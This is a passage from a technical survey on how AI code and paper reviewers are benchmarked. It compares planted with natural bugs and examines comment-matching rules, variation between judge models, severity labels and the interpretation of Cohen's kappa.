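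OpenAI similarly found that CriticGPT's lead over human reviewers was narrower on natural bugs than on inserted ones. Software testers had seen a similar gap with fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) found that fuzzers discovered synthetic bugs significantly faster than organic ones. One reason is that the injection tools put bugs on program paths they could already reach.

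Deliberate bugs are not always the easiest, though. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) used a coding agent to create bugs in two ways. They either told it to break a program on purpose or asked it to add a feature and kept the result if existing tests then failed. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 54.6% of the deliberate bugs and 41.4% of the accidental ones. GPT-5 showed a similar gap, but GPT-4o did better on the accidental bugs. The accidental bugs came with changes about ten times as long, which may explain much of the difference. Sonnet 4 repaired 63.5% of a third set, made by undoing commits in real projects, so those bugs were easier for it than the agent's deliberate ones. These figures measure repair, and a bug that is hard to fix may still be easy to notice.

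### Natural bugs that were not bugs

Natural defects need checking as much as planted ones do. Mahmud started with 120 pairs and found six in which the "buggy" module did the same job as the correct one. Three had a built-in delay that made their output lag behind the test's clock. The other three failed because of how the simulator handles starting values. Reviewers passed these six modules in 59 of 72 verdicts, and each pass counted as a miss under the answer key.

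Those 59 verdicts were half of the 118 apparent misses in the original set. Removing the six pairs raised the reviewers' combined recall from 91.8% to 95.7%. It also eliminated the false finding that most reviewers missed 30–50% of the bugs written by one fine-tuned code generator. All of those apparent misses came from the three modules with delays.

Most of Mahmud's bugs and all the mutants come from a collection in Zhu and Ranawat's *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?* (2026). Zhu and Ranawat had a similar problem when scoring repairs. In one group of results, simulation and formal equivalence checking, which tests mathematically whether two circuits behave alike, gave conflicting results on whether a specification helped or hurt. Almost all the disagreement came from how they treated resets and the first clock cycle. A simulator can mislabel a mutant in the same way, but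 the experimenter at least knows which line to examine.

### The fall from 0.847 to 0.066

In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) report a much larger gap between planted and natural bugs. They tested five models on 100 short code changes with planted bugs and on 50 real pull requests that fixed bugs in well-known projects.

| Model | F1, planted | F1, real | Comments per real pull request |
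|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.847 | 0.066 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.796 | 0.050 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.753 | 0.038 | 0.9 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.804 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 0.774 | 0.008 | 0.1 |

The synthetic and natural bug sets that Kumar and colleagues compared differ in much more than the origin of their bugs. The experiment therefore can't support their conclusion that tests on synthetic bugs may overstate a model's ability by up to twelve times.

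The most obvious difference between planted and real changes is length, with medians of 5 and 117 lines. Kumar and colleagues call length the dominant predictor of F1, but their data cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of whether a change was planted or real. The planted changes have at most 40 lines and the real ones at least 20, so every change under 10 lines was planted and every change over 50 was real. Only ten changes have 10 to 50 lines, and about eight of those were planted.

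The planted and real defects were also labeled differently. Kumar and colleagues knew exactly what they had planted. For the real pull requests, they counted each block of code that the fix removed or changed as a bug location. Fixes often include some tidying, and nobody checked the labels by hand. They also don't say whether they reversed the fixes before showing them to the reviewers. If they didn't, the reviewers saw changes that removed the bugs, and a good reviewer might correctly have reported nothing.

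Each planted change had one bug, while the real pull requests had nearly five labels each on average. Claude Haiku 4.5's hits and misses over all 150 changes add up to 336, and subtracting one for each planted change leaves roughly 240 labels for the 50 real pull requests. Haiku made about two comments on each real pull request, so even if every comment had matched a different label, its F1 would have been only about 0.59. GLM-5 Turbo made so few comments that its F1 could not have been much above 0.04. The number of defects per item also affects precision.

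The matching rule was nominally the same for both sets. A comment had to name the right file, come within five lines of the label and describe a compatible type of problem, and a judge model decided the unclear cases. The rule is easy to satisfy when a five-line change contains one known bug. It is harder to satisfy in a long pull request, where a reviewer may describe a bug where its effects appear instead of where the developer fixed it.

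The mix of bug types probably changed as well. The planted bugs included familiar security errors, such as passwords left in the code. In the two sets combined, every model found about 70% of the security defects, but the best model found only 24.5% of the logic defects. But some planted bugs were hard to find. They included inefficient database queries, and four of the five models found no performance defects.

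Kumar and colleagues report a recall of 0.293 for Haiku alone but 0.226 for the combined findings of Haiku and Sonnet. These figures are hard to reconcile, because adding a second reviewer's findings can't lower recall if the scoring stays the same.

The same paper provides the best evidence that the test itself caused much of the drop. Kumar and colleagues also ran Haiku on Martian's Code Review Benchmark, which has 50 other real pull requests and 136 human-curated comments. Haiku's F1 there was 0.364, more than five times its score on the first set of real pull requests, although both sets contained natural defects. Planted bugs may still be easier to find than natural ones, but the fall from 0.847 to 0.066 is not a usable estimate of how much easier.

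### Realism and a complete answer key

Reviewers will face natural defects in use, but nobody has a complete list of those. Experimenters know every defect they planted, but planted defects may be unlike the errors that people and models usually make. A list of planted defects also omits any errors already in the material. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) planted security holes in code from GitHub and counted reports of genuine older holes as false positives.

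MCR-Bench is a carefully labelled set of natural defects. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Dynamic*, built it from merged pull requests in which a human reviewer had asked for changes and the developer had made them. It has 2,269 review tasks in five programming languages, with an average of 2.37 defects each. A language model extracted the defects from the reviewers' comments three times, and the set includes only tasks on which all three runs agreed. Two developers then checked each task separately and agreed well (Cohen's kappa was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). A third developer helped settle the remaining differences.

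The resulting answer key is a reliable record of what human reviewers noticed, but it omits any defect that none of them raised. Zheng, Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by dropping pull requests that were later found to have introduced bugs. But this also removes the bugs that human reviewers missed, which is where a second reviewer would be most useful. They acknowledge that requiring three runs to agree may have removed other difficult cases.

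About 65% of the defects in MCR-Bench concern maintainability, such as unclear names, layout or missing tests. Only 35% affect what the program does, which is the kind most planted-bug sets contain. The models also saw the earlier discussion of each pull request, so they could sometimes find an unresolved defect by reading what a person had already written about it. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, with an F1 of 0.551. It scored 0.066 and 0.364 on two other sets of real pull requests, so differences between sets greatly affect the score even when no defects are planted.

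Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, show how much an incomplete answer key can distort precision. They took 20 code repositories as they stood at the start of 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They had coding agents search the old code for bugs. No configuration found more than 20.8% of the fixed bugs, and at most 8.1% of an agent's findings matched one of those bugs. But a panel of models judged 84% of a sample of the unmatched findings to be real bugs. A person graded 180 findings without seeing the panel's verdicts and agreed with the panel on 93% of those that both had decided.

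Maintainers would keep fixing old bugs after the 18 months ended. Paina and colleagues estimate that an agent that found exactly the bugs maintainers would fix within five to ten years would score only 26–47% on precision. Some of the fixed bugs may not be real. Paina and colleagues manually checked 100 of them and rejected 12.

Agents and maintainers also found different types of bug. Local errors, such as wrong arithmetic or wrong comparisons, made up 19% of the agents' findings but 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Incomplete handling of inputs, such as a missing branch for a supported format, made up 8% of the agents' findings and 18% of the maintainers' fixes. Changing one operator tends to produce a local error, so a test built from such changes may contain too many of the bugs that models readily report and too few of the omissions that maintainers often fix.

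### Defects in the training data

A reviewer may do well on a public bug because its training data included the answer. When a project fixes a bug, the repair, the bug report and the discussion usually stay online, where they can be collected for training. This problem, called training-data contamination, is a particular risk for sets such as MCR-Bench, which uses merged pull requests from popular public projects. Zheng, Wang and colleagues do not discuss it among the threats to their results.

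Contamination can affect planted defects as well. A model that has memorised the original may detect the edit more easily, which would raise recall, and may recognise a clean control as the accepted version, which would lower the false-positive rate. Mahmud notes that the correct modules for 97 of the 114 pairs come from a public benchmark and may be in the models' training data. Reviewers did better on those pairs than on the 17 from a newer source, but the newer designs are also longer.

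Memory could explain part of the gap on the 42 shared designs, because a mutant is one edit away from a module that the reviewer may know, while a natural bug is in new code that another model wrote. But the reviewers rejected about a fifth of the correct modules in those designs, so they can't have recognised those modules reliably.

The simplest protection against models recalling material from training is to use recent work, as FLAWS did. An experimenter can also compare detection rates on defects that became public at different times. The agents in PROBE did no better on bugs that maintainers fixed early in the 18 months than on those fixed later. If they had been recalling fixes from training, they would probably have done better on the early ones, though the test is weak if most of the fixes came after the models' training data ended.

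Sonwane and colleagues' feature-adding method partly avoids the choice between natural and planted defects. The agent writes new code, so there is no public fix for a reviewer to have memorized, and the agent's mistakes are accidental. A failing test confirms that something is wrong. But the existing tests catch only some kinds of mistake, and a change of more than 400 lines may contain others that nobody has listed.

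## Deciding whether a comment found the defect

Review comments are written in ordinary language, so measuring recall requires a matching step to determine which planted defects they found. The matcher, which may be a program, a language model or a person, compares the review with the record of a planted defect and marks the defect as found or not found. Every comment-level score depends on these results, so changing the matching rule can change a reviewer's recall even if its reviews stay the same.

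### Location, meaning or both

A location rule compares the location a comment points to with the defect's location. For code, the comment usually has to identify the right file and a line within some tolerance of the defect. For papers, the rule can measure overlap between the text the comment quotes and the altered text, as in FLAWS's automated metric. Location rules take little compute and always give the same result, but they don't account for the comment's content.

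A meaning rule instead compares the reviewer's explanation with the recorded defect, and it also works for omissions. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark of gaps in written specifications for research ideas, gives a model the specification, the recorded defect with its supporting evidence, and the reviewer's description. The model decides whether the reviewer identified the same concrete implementation decision as the recorded defect.

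*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) requires a comment to match the planted error in both location and meaning. A program first checks that the comment's quotation and the altered passage overlap by at least 75%. A judge model then rates how well the comment's explanation identifies the error on a scale from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counts as a hit. A loose location rule does little harm when a judge checks the meaning afterwards. In a test on 58 errors in mathematics papers, lowering the overlap threshold to 50% raised the number of comment-error pairs that reached the judge from 138 to 377, but the number of detected errors rose only from 25 to 27.

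Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, adds up the two kinds of evidence. The test has 150 planted errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. A comment gets 3 points for naming the exact line or 1 for coming within five lines, up to 4 for sharing keywords with the record of the error, and 1 for giving the right type of error. A comment with at least two points counts as a hit. Naming the exact line is therefore enough by itself, as Song acknowledges. A comment within five lines that gives the right type of error also counts, whatever else it says.

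Several judges can also vote. Zubeldia and colleagues use a panel from three model families, which makes the result less dependent on any one model. Recall still depends on the voting rule, and is higher when one judge's "found" is enough than when all three must agree.

### The right line but the wrong fault

The function that OpenAI's contractors tampered with returns *n* references to one empty list instead of *n* separate lists. Suppose the fault is on line 12. A reviewer who comments, "Line 12 does not check whether *n* is negative," has the right line but the wrong fault. Another reviewer comments on line 40, where the program uses the result, "Adding an item to one row changes every row, because they are all the same list." This reviewer has described the right fault, but at the line where its effects appear.

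| Matching rule | Line 12, wrong fault | Line 40, right fault |
|---|---|---|
| Location, within five lines | found | not found |
| Meaning | not found | found |
| Location and meaning | not found | not found |
| Song's points | found | found if it shares enough keywords |
| Judge model | depends on the prompt and the judge | probably found |
| Panel of three, majority vote | found if two judges accept it | probably found |

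Whether the judge accepts the first comment, about negative numbers, depends on how closely a comment must match the known bug. In the standard prompt for *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tell the judge to accept a comment that identifies the bug or relates to the same issue. The first comment arguably qualifies, because it complains about the same expression. Under their strict prompt, a comment must identify the same defect, edge case, incorrect behaviour or logical flaw, and the first comment identifies none of these.

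Requiring a comment to match the defect in both location and meaning excludes comments about the wrong fault, but it also rejects the useful comment on line 40. Meaning is the better criterion for testing whether the reviewer understood the defect. Mahmud's audit of explanations applied that criterion to item-level verdicts.

### Duplicates and vague comments

In one-to-one matching, each planted defect can produce at most one hit, and each comment can match at most one defect. Without the first limit, a reviewer can raise its score by repeating itself. The original *CR-Bench* paper defines recall as total bug hits divided by the number of bugs, and Pereira and colleagues classify each comment separately. Taken literally, that formula counts a bug twice if two comments identify it, so recall could exceed 100%. *CR-Bench-v2* checks only whether at least one comment identifies the bug.

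Duplicate comments affect precision too. Suppose a reviewer makes five comments: two describe the planted bug and three match nothing. Its precision is 40% if both count as hits, 20% if the second counts as a false alarm, and 25% if the experimenter merges the two. Merging seems fairest, since a repeat is neither a new finding nor a false claim.

The limit of one defect per comment deals with comments that list several suspicions in the hope that one is right, but not with vague comments such as "the error handling here needs more care", which could fit many defects. An experimenter can measure how often a matcher accepts such comments by pairing reviews with defects from other items, so that any match is accidental. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) did this for a model matcher, which accepted none of 298 mismatched pairs from a set of news summaries and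 3 of 300 from RAGTruth, a set of answers that models wrote from retrieved passages. The matcher evidently didn't accept comments merely for being roughly the right kind of complaint. But the test is easy to pass because a defect from another item usually concerns a different subject. Pairing a comment with a different defect from the same item would be a harder test.

### How a lenient rule favours long reviews

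Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak also found a case in which the matching rule decided the result of an experiment. Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed 400 RAGTruth answers containing 562 errors that people had marked. It reviewed each answer with and without the passages on which the answer was based, and the experimenters pooled its complaints over three runs. They then matched the complaints to the errors in two ways:

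| Matching rule | Errors found without the passages | Errors found with the passages |
|---|---|---|
| A model decides | 65% | 91% |
| Overlap with quoted text | 95% | 92% |

The passages raised recall by 26 points under the model matcher, but the gain disappeared under quote overlap because the reviewer without the passages quoted enough of each answer to cover nearly every error. In a related test on error-free answers, three reviewers flagged 73–80% of the text without passages and 25–57% with them. A reviewer could get perfect recall by quoting every answer in full under the overlap rule but not under the model matcher, although the paper calls the overlap rule "strict" and the model matcher "generous".

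Matching by line number also favours long reviews. With a tolerance of five lines either way, one comment covers 11 lines, so ten well-spaced comments cover a 110-line program. Even a rule that rarely errs on a single comment can be lenient towards a long review. If each comment has an independent 2% chance of matching a given defect by accident, the chance of a false match on that defect is about 10% for a review with five comments and 33% for one with 20. Extra comments can never lower recall, so reports of recall should include the number of comments.

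### How much depends on the judge

*CR-Bench-v2* has 174 pull requests with one labelled defect each. Pereira and colleagues collected reviews from nine systems and had three judge models score the same comments. The known-defect detection rate is comment-level recall. The usefulness rate is the share of comments that identify the labelled defect or make another valid suggestion. The table shows five of the systems. "Self-review" means the model went back over its review to look for missed bugs.

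| System | Detection: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Detection: GPT-5.4 | Detection: DeepSeek V4 Flash | Usefulness, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single pass | 26.4% | 31.0% | 29.3% | 77.8–99.1% |
| GPT-5.2, self-review | 32.2% | 34.5% | 32.2% | 80.4–99.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, single pass | 21.3% | 25.9% | 23.0% | 36.6–95.5% |
| GPT-5-mini, self-review | 28.2% | 37.4% | 35.6% | 41.7–97.5% |
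| Gemini Code Assist | 7.5% | 8.1% | 8.6% | 58.1–98.1% |

The choice of judge changed each of the nine systems' detection rates by between 1.1 and 9.2 points, enough to change which system ranked first. GPT-5.2 with self-review ranked first when Claude was the judge, and GPT-5-mini with self-review ranked first under the other two judges. However, with only 174 pull requests, the leading rates have confidence intervals of about seven points either way, so neither system is clearly better under any of the judges.

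Comparisons between the single-pass and self-review versions of a model were more stable. Self-review raised the detection rate for all four models under all three judges, significantly in 8 of the 12 comparisons. A judge that credits too many detections to one version probably does the same for the other, so much of its error cancels out when the two are compared. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak saw the same pattern when they replaced the matcher on the news summaries. The new matcher credited about 20 points less both with and without the source article, so the gap between the two conditions barely changed.

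The usefulness rate depended far more on the judge, varying by up to 59 points for the same comments. The judge receives a description of the known bug, the names of the files changed in the fix, and the comment with its file and line, but not the code. It can therefore compare the comment with the description, but has little basis for deciding whether an unrelated claim about the program is true. The standard prompt also includes an instruction to treat a comment as valid unless it is really unhelpful.

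Changing the prompt had a large effect too. For GPT-5.2's single-pass comments, the nine combinations of three judges and three prompts gave detection rates from 21.8% to 31.0% and usefulness rates from 15.4% to 99.1%. A prompt's name is a poor guide to how generous a judge's verdicts will be, since all three judges gave lower usefulness rates under the "lenient" prompt than under the standard one, and two gave lower rates under "lenient" than under "strict".

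### Reviews with few comments

Some systems deliberately return a short list. Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight fields and measured recall for three review systems and for models with a single prompt. These are some of the results on the 24 papers that they gave to every system:

| System | Model | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAIReview | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% |
| Single prompt | GPT-5.5 | 59.8% |
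| OpenAIReview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 55.8% |
| Single prompt | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 31.0% |
| Reviewer3 | undisclosed | 26.5% |
| 'coarse | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.7% |

OpenAIReview, an open-source system from the Chicago Human+AI Lab, works through a paper passage by passage. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Reviewer3 and 'coarse' score lower because they report only the 5 to 10 most important problems, so recall on planted errors understates their value.

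A short list of comments limits recall. If each comment can match only one error, a system that returns ten comments on a paper with 40 planted errors can't score above 25%. The papers in this test had a median of 46 planted errors, but the recall figures use fewer of them, and the matching rule lets one comment match several.

The explanation is plausible for Reviewer3, which averaged 7.4 comments per paper on a separate set of conference papers, compared with 19 for OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5. It is weaker for 'coarse, which averaged about 18 with DeepSeek on those papers, so a limit of ten can't easily explain why it had the lowest recall in the table. However, the conference papers had no planted errors, and the tools may have made a different number of comments on the papers that did.

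A fairer comparison gives every system the same number of comments. Recall within the first *k* comments is

planted defects matched by at least one of the first *k* comments ÷ all planted defects.

Suppose a paper has 20 planted errors. Reviewer A finds 12 of the errors in 30 comments, and reviewer B finds six in ten comments, so their overall recall is 60% and 30%. If only four of A's hits are in its first ten comments, A's recall within ten comments is 20%, which is lower than B's 30%. The FLAWS results for the top one, three and ten passages use the same kind of cutoff.

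This measure assumes that reviewers put their most important comments first. A system that lists comments in page order would be scored mainly on the opening pages, so the experimenter should ask for a ranking or sort the comments by the reviewer's own severity ratings. The score also still has a ceiling when a paper has more than *k* planted defects. Dividing by *k* then removes the ceiling, but a reviewer can still lose credit for putting a serious natural defect ahead of a trivial planted one. The score also doesn't reflect the quality of the other comments, so one hit followed by nine invented problems scores the same as one hit followed by nine sound suggestions.

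*IdeaAMBIG* sets the tightest limit, allowing the reviewer to report only its strongest finding. A reviewer that picks a different real defect gets no credit. A variant of the test removes the limit and asks for every defect that meets the same criteria, so it can distinguish failing to notice a defect from failing to rank it first.

### What a benchmark should publish

Benchmark designers should publish their matching rule in enough detail for someone else to apply it, including the line tolerance or overlap threshold, the judge's prompt, what the judge can see and how duplicates count. They should also score the same comments with judges from different model families and report how often the judges agree.

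Raw agreement can be misleadingly high when hits are rare. In the first *CR-Bench*, only 3.56% of GPT-5.2's single-pass comments were hits, so a judge that rejected every comment would have agreed with the labels more than 96% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. *SWR-Bench* (2025) reports kappas of about 0.71 to 0.87 between pairs of people, pairs of models, and people and models when deciding whether a review had hit a known issue. Narrow questions seem to help. When *SWR-Bench* compared two reports of the same change, counting hits and false positives matched people's preferences better than giving each report an overall quality score. On MCR-Bench, Zheng, Wang and colleagues found that asking a judge whether a comment identified a specific defect produced the labels closest to those given by people.

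Models can agree and still share a mistake, so people should check a sample of both accepted and rejected matches. Wrongly accepted matches inflate recall, and wrongly rejected ones lower it. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), which tests methods for finding known security holes, gives a good example of such a check. Two security researchers labelled 50 findings without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with each other every time. The judge's verdicts matched theirs on 48 findings, and the other two were wrong rejections. The experimenters then checked every match the judge had accepted and found only one that was wrong. On this evidence, the judge is more likely to understate recall than to inflate it.

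The equivalent check in *CR-Bench-v2* was less reassuring. Three developers sorted 60 comments into bug hits, valid suggestions and noise, and each pair of developers agreed on between 48% and 75% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as the judge, matched the majority on 71.7%. Pereira and colleagues also used a test that compares the judge with each person in turn and gives it an allowance for being cheaper. With an allowance of 0.2 or less, Claude could not replace any of the developers, and with 0.3 it could replace two. Its most common mistake was to label a bug hit as a valid suggestion, which would make detection rates based on its labels too low. But the developers checked only one of the three judges, on comments from one system, so their labels can't show which judge was most accurate.

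## Severity labels and what they change

The recall figures so far treat every defect alike, so a reviewer gains as much from reporting a spelling mistake as from reporting a wrong formula. Many experimenters therefore give each defect a severity label, but they use the word for three different things:

- Harm is the damage that a defect does if nobody catches it.
- Visibility is how easily a reviewer can see the defect.
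- Urgency is how strongly the reviewer words the comment, for example by calling a problem "critical" or a reason to reject the paper.

A defect can be very harmful and almost invisible. One of the papers that Zubeldia and colleagues altered has a formula for the scattering of light by electrons, which includes the sum of (1 + 4*E*)^(−*n*) ÷ *n*² for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. They changed one character, so that the sum starts at 0 instead of 1. The first term now divides by zero, so the formula no longer gives a value. They label this error "subtle", and they give the same label to a harmless edit that changed "negligible effect" to "negligible affect".

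On MCR-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that most models caught severe code defects more often than minor ones. They suggest that severe defects affect a program's behaviour more strongly, while spotting minor ones can depend on subtler cues such as a project's conventions. High recall on severe defects may therefore reflect how easy they are to see as much as any skill at judging which defects matter.

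A reviewer can be right about a flaw but misjudge its severity. Jin (2026), in *What Makes a Good AI Review?*, compared four AI review systems with the official reviews of 48 machine-learning papers, half of them accepted. Most of the systems presented between 25% and 55% of their concerns about the accepted papers as decisive. These figures are approximate because most of the systems do not label severity, so Jin had to infer it from the structure and wording of each review. Under Jin's definition, the area chairs treated none of the official reviewers' concerns about the accepted papers as a reason to reject. Many of the systems' concerns may have been valid but overstated, although area chairs can also accept a paper with a serious flaw.

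### Thirty papers with errors at three levels

Zubeldia and colleagues ran the most detailed test of how detection varies with an error's severity label. They took 15 astrophysics preprints from one day in April 2026 and 15 machine-learning preprints from one day in July, after the knowledge cut-off of every model in the test. A language model then planted four types of error at three levels:

| Type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
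|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | small shift in a quoted value | wrong kind of method attributed to the cited paper | reversal of the cited conclusion |
| Numerics | second decimal differs between abstract and body | two digits swapped | percentages that add up to more than 100 |
| Mathematics | wrong sign on a minor term | product in place of a sum | mismatched units |
| General issues | typo | methods and results that disagree | abstract that contradicts the body |

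Each paper had three altered copies, each with one error of each of the four types, and one unaltered copy. Every combination of type and level appeared once per paper, except that one paper had too few equations for the mathematics errors. This gave 357 errors. A program confirmed that each edit changed the text and that the paper still compiled, but it did not check whether the new text was wrong, so some edits may not be real errors, as in FLAWS.

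The table shows average detection rates for the ten reviewers in astrophysics and nine in machine learning that found more than a few errors.

| Type | Field | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | astrophysics | 8.7% | 13.1% | 24.3% |
| Citations | machine learning | 21.5% | 31.1% | 51.9% |
| Numerics | astrophysics | 53.6% | 58.7% | 72.0% |
| Numerics | machine learning | 57.0% | 69.6% | 71.1% |
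| Mathematics | astrophysics | 47.3% | 40.4% | 59.3% |
| Mathematics | machine learning | 54.8% | 58.5% | 64.4% |
| General issues | astrophysics | 53.5% | 41.0% | 69.3% |
| General issues | machine learning | 71.1% | 45.2% | 80.7% |

Reviewers found blatant errors more often than subtle ones in every row, but the trend across severity levels was statistically significant only for citations in astrophysics and for citations, numerics and mathematics in machine learning. For general issues, reviewers found subtle errors more often than clear ones. Zubeldia and colleagues explain that a typo or repeated word is easier to spot than a mismatch between methods and results, or a reference to evidence missing from the paper.

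The levels grade how blatant an error is compared with others of its type, and Zubeldia and colleagues warn against comparing levels across types. In astrophysics, reviewers found subtle numerical errors more than twice as often as blatant citation errors. A reviewer can catch a numerical error by comparing two passages of the paper, but may have to read another paper to catch a false citation.

Each altered copy contained four errors. Zubeldia and colleagues found no sign that a blatant error distracted the reviewer from a subtle one. Detection was 47% when the worst of the other three errors was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant. They could not test whether having other errors in the copy affected detection, because no copy had only one.

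### Twelve reviewers and the 50-point spread

The twelve reviewers included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each with two prompts. The short prompt was one sentence asking for a journal referee's report. The long one was 978 lines long and explained what to check and how. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and fetch papers, also received both prompts. Zubeldia and colleagues built another of the reviewers, Skepthical. It combines models from three companies with programs that check calculations, and it retrieves cited papers.

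The last two columns give the share of each reviewer's flags on clean copies that were false.

| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | False flags, astrophysics | False flags, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
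| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 37.3% | 51.1% | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| Claude Code, short prompt | 28.8% | 34.4% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 61.0% | 73.3% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |

The remaining three were public tools. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which Zubeldia and colleagues ran only on astrophysics, found 40.7% of the errors. Two small open models trained for reviewing found less than 3% in either field.

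With the same short prompt, GPT-5.5's recall was about 50 percentage points higher than Gemini's in both fields. This gap is larger than the one between subtle and blatant errors, which is 10 to 30 points in every row of the previous table. But the short prompt did not ask the model to check equations or citations, so the gap between models partly reflects what each one puts in a referee report by default. The long prompt reduced that gap to 24 points in astrophysics and 30 in machine learning, mostly by raising Gemini's recall.

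Zubeldia and colleagues also tried a 471-word prompt that named the four types of error but gave no detailed instructions. It produced most of the long prompt's gain in detection, but in astrophysics the three models' share of false flags rose to between 17% and 27%. GPT-5.5 with this prompt found 68.9% of the astrophysics errors, almost as many as Skepthical. Skepthical's main advantage there was its lower share of false flags, 2.8% against 17.1%.

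Tools helped where the reviewer used them. In astrophysics, Claude Code with the long prompt wrote and ran Python scripts and found 91% of the numerical errors. It could have downloaded the cited papers but never did, and it found only 27% of the citation errors. Skepthical, which has to retrieve cited papers, found 47%. Retrieval gave no such advantage in machine learning, where several reviewers that retrieved nothing found 58–60% of the citation errors. More of those errors were detectable from general knowledge of the field, such as a well-known method credited to the wrong paper, and the models also seemed to know that literature better.

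A panel of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash decided whether each review had found each error. When the judges were split or unsure, another call to Claude, with the full paper, made the final decision. All three judges agreed in 93.5% of first-round decisions, and they did not tend to favour reviewers from their own company. One of the study's authors also judged 132 of the cases, all on a single astrophysics paper, without seeing the panel's verdicts. The author agreed with the panel in 127 cases. In the other five, the panel had credited a detection that the author rejected, so the published detection rates may be slightly high.

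### Verdicts on the clean copies

Mathematics flags were by far the least reliable. Across the systems built on leading models, the checkers judged 30% of mathematics flags false on clean astrophysics papers and 67% on clean machine-learning papers. For general issues, the figure was 3%. Mathematics flags made up half of all false flags in both fields.

The contrast is large, but the two kinds of claims were checked differently. GPT-4.1 first extracted the definite claims from each review. A program with computer algebra and unit checks then tested the mathematics claims, while three language models voted on the general issues. Those models agreed only moderately (correlations of 0.32 to 0.58), and no person checked their verdicts. If they accepted too many complaints, the 3% figure is too low. The mathematics program is also part of Skepthical, which may give Skepthical an advantage on the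 mathematics claims.

A reviewer's share of false flags can rise even when it makes fewer of them, if the mix of its complaints changes. On the clean machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 made 131 flags with the short prompt, 12 of them false, and 69 with the long prompt, 9 of them false. The share of false flags rose from 9% to 13% because the long prompt removed many general comments, which are rarely wrong.

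### Severity and visibility in natural bugs

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) labelled severity and visibility separately in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. Their benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects, each built around a natural bug. Human reviewers caught half of the bugs before the code was merged, and developers found the other half later. In a sample of 40 bugs, 37 were real defects that a reviewer could have detected from the material provided. The reviewer does not know that the change contains a bug and has to rank its comments by severity. The main score is the share of bugs that its top five comments identify.

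Claude Opus 5 did best, finding 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those caught later. The ranking was useful, since 89% of the bugs the reviewers found appeared in the top three comments. But every task contains a bug, so the test does not measure how often a reviewer would put a false alarm at the top of its list.

A language model labelled how severe each bug was and whether a reviewer could see it from the changed lines alone. Yang and colleagues then estimated how each property related to detection, controlling for the other property and for factors such as the size of the change. The odds of detection were 1.9 times as high for severe bugs and 2.6 times as high for visible ones. If a reviewer would otherwise have a 50% chance of finding a bug, these ratios correspond to chances of about 66% and 72%. Errors in the model's labels could have affected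 both estimates.

Visibility also partly explains why reviewers' scores fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from two private repositories at one company. Only 23% of those bugs were visible from the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source set. Adjusting for this difference closed about a fifth of the gap. Most misses happened after the reviewer had opened the right file. Reviewers opened it in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%.

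### Agreement on severity labels

Yang and colleagues checked the model's labels against human labels on 40 bugs. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.64 for severity and 0.68 for visibility. When they merged the four severity levels into two (critical or high, and medium or low), kappa rose to 0.90.

Kappa corrects for agreement by chance with this formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

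Chance agreement is how often the raters would match if each assigned labels at random but kept to their usual proportions. A kappa of 0 means the raters agree no more often than chance. On the usual scale, set out in *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026), a kappa of 0.61–0.80 is "substantial" agreement and anything above that is "almost perfect".

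If both raters used the four severity levels equally often, they would agree by chance 25% of the time, and a kappa of 0.64 would mean that they agreed on 73% of the bugs, or about 29 of the 40. If the levels were merged into two equally common groups, critical or high and medium or low, chance agreement would be 50%, and a kappa of 0.90 would mean agreement on 95%, or 38 of 40. Nine of the 11 disagreements over the four levels would then be within a group, and only two would be between groups.

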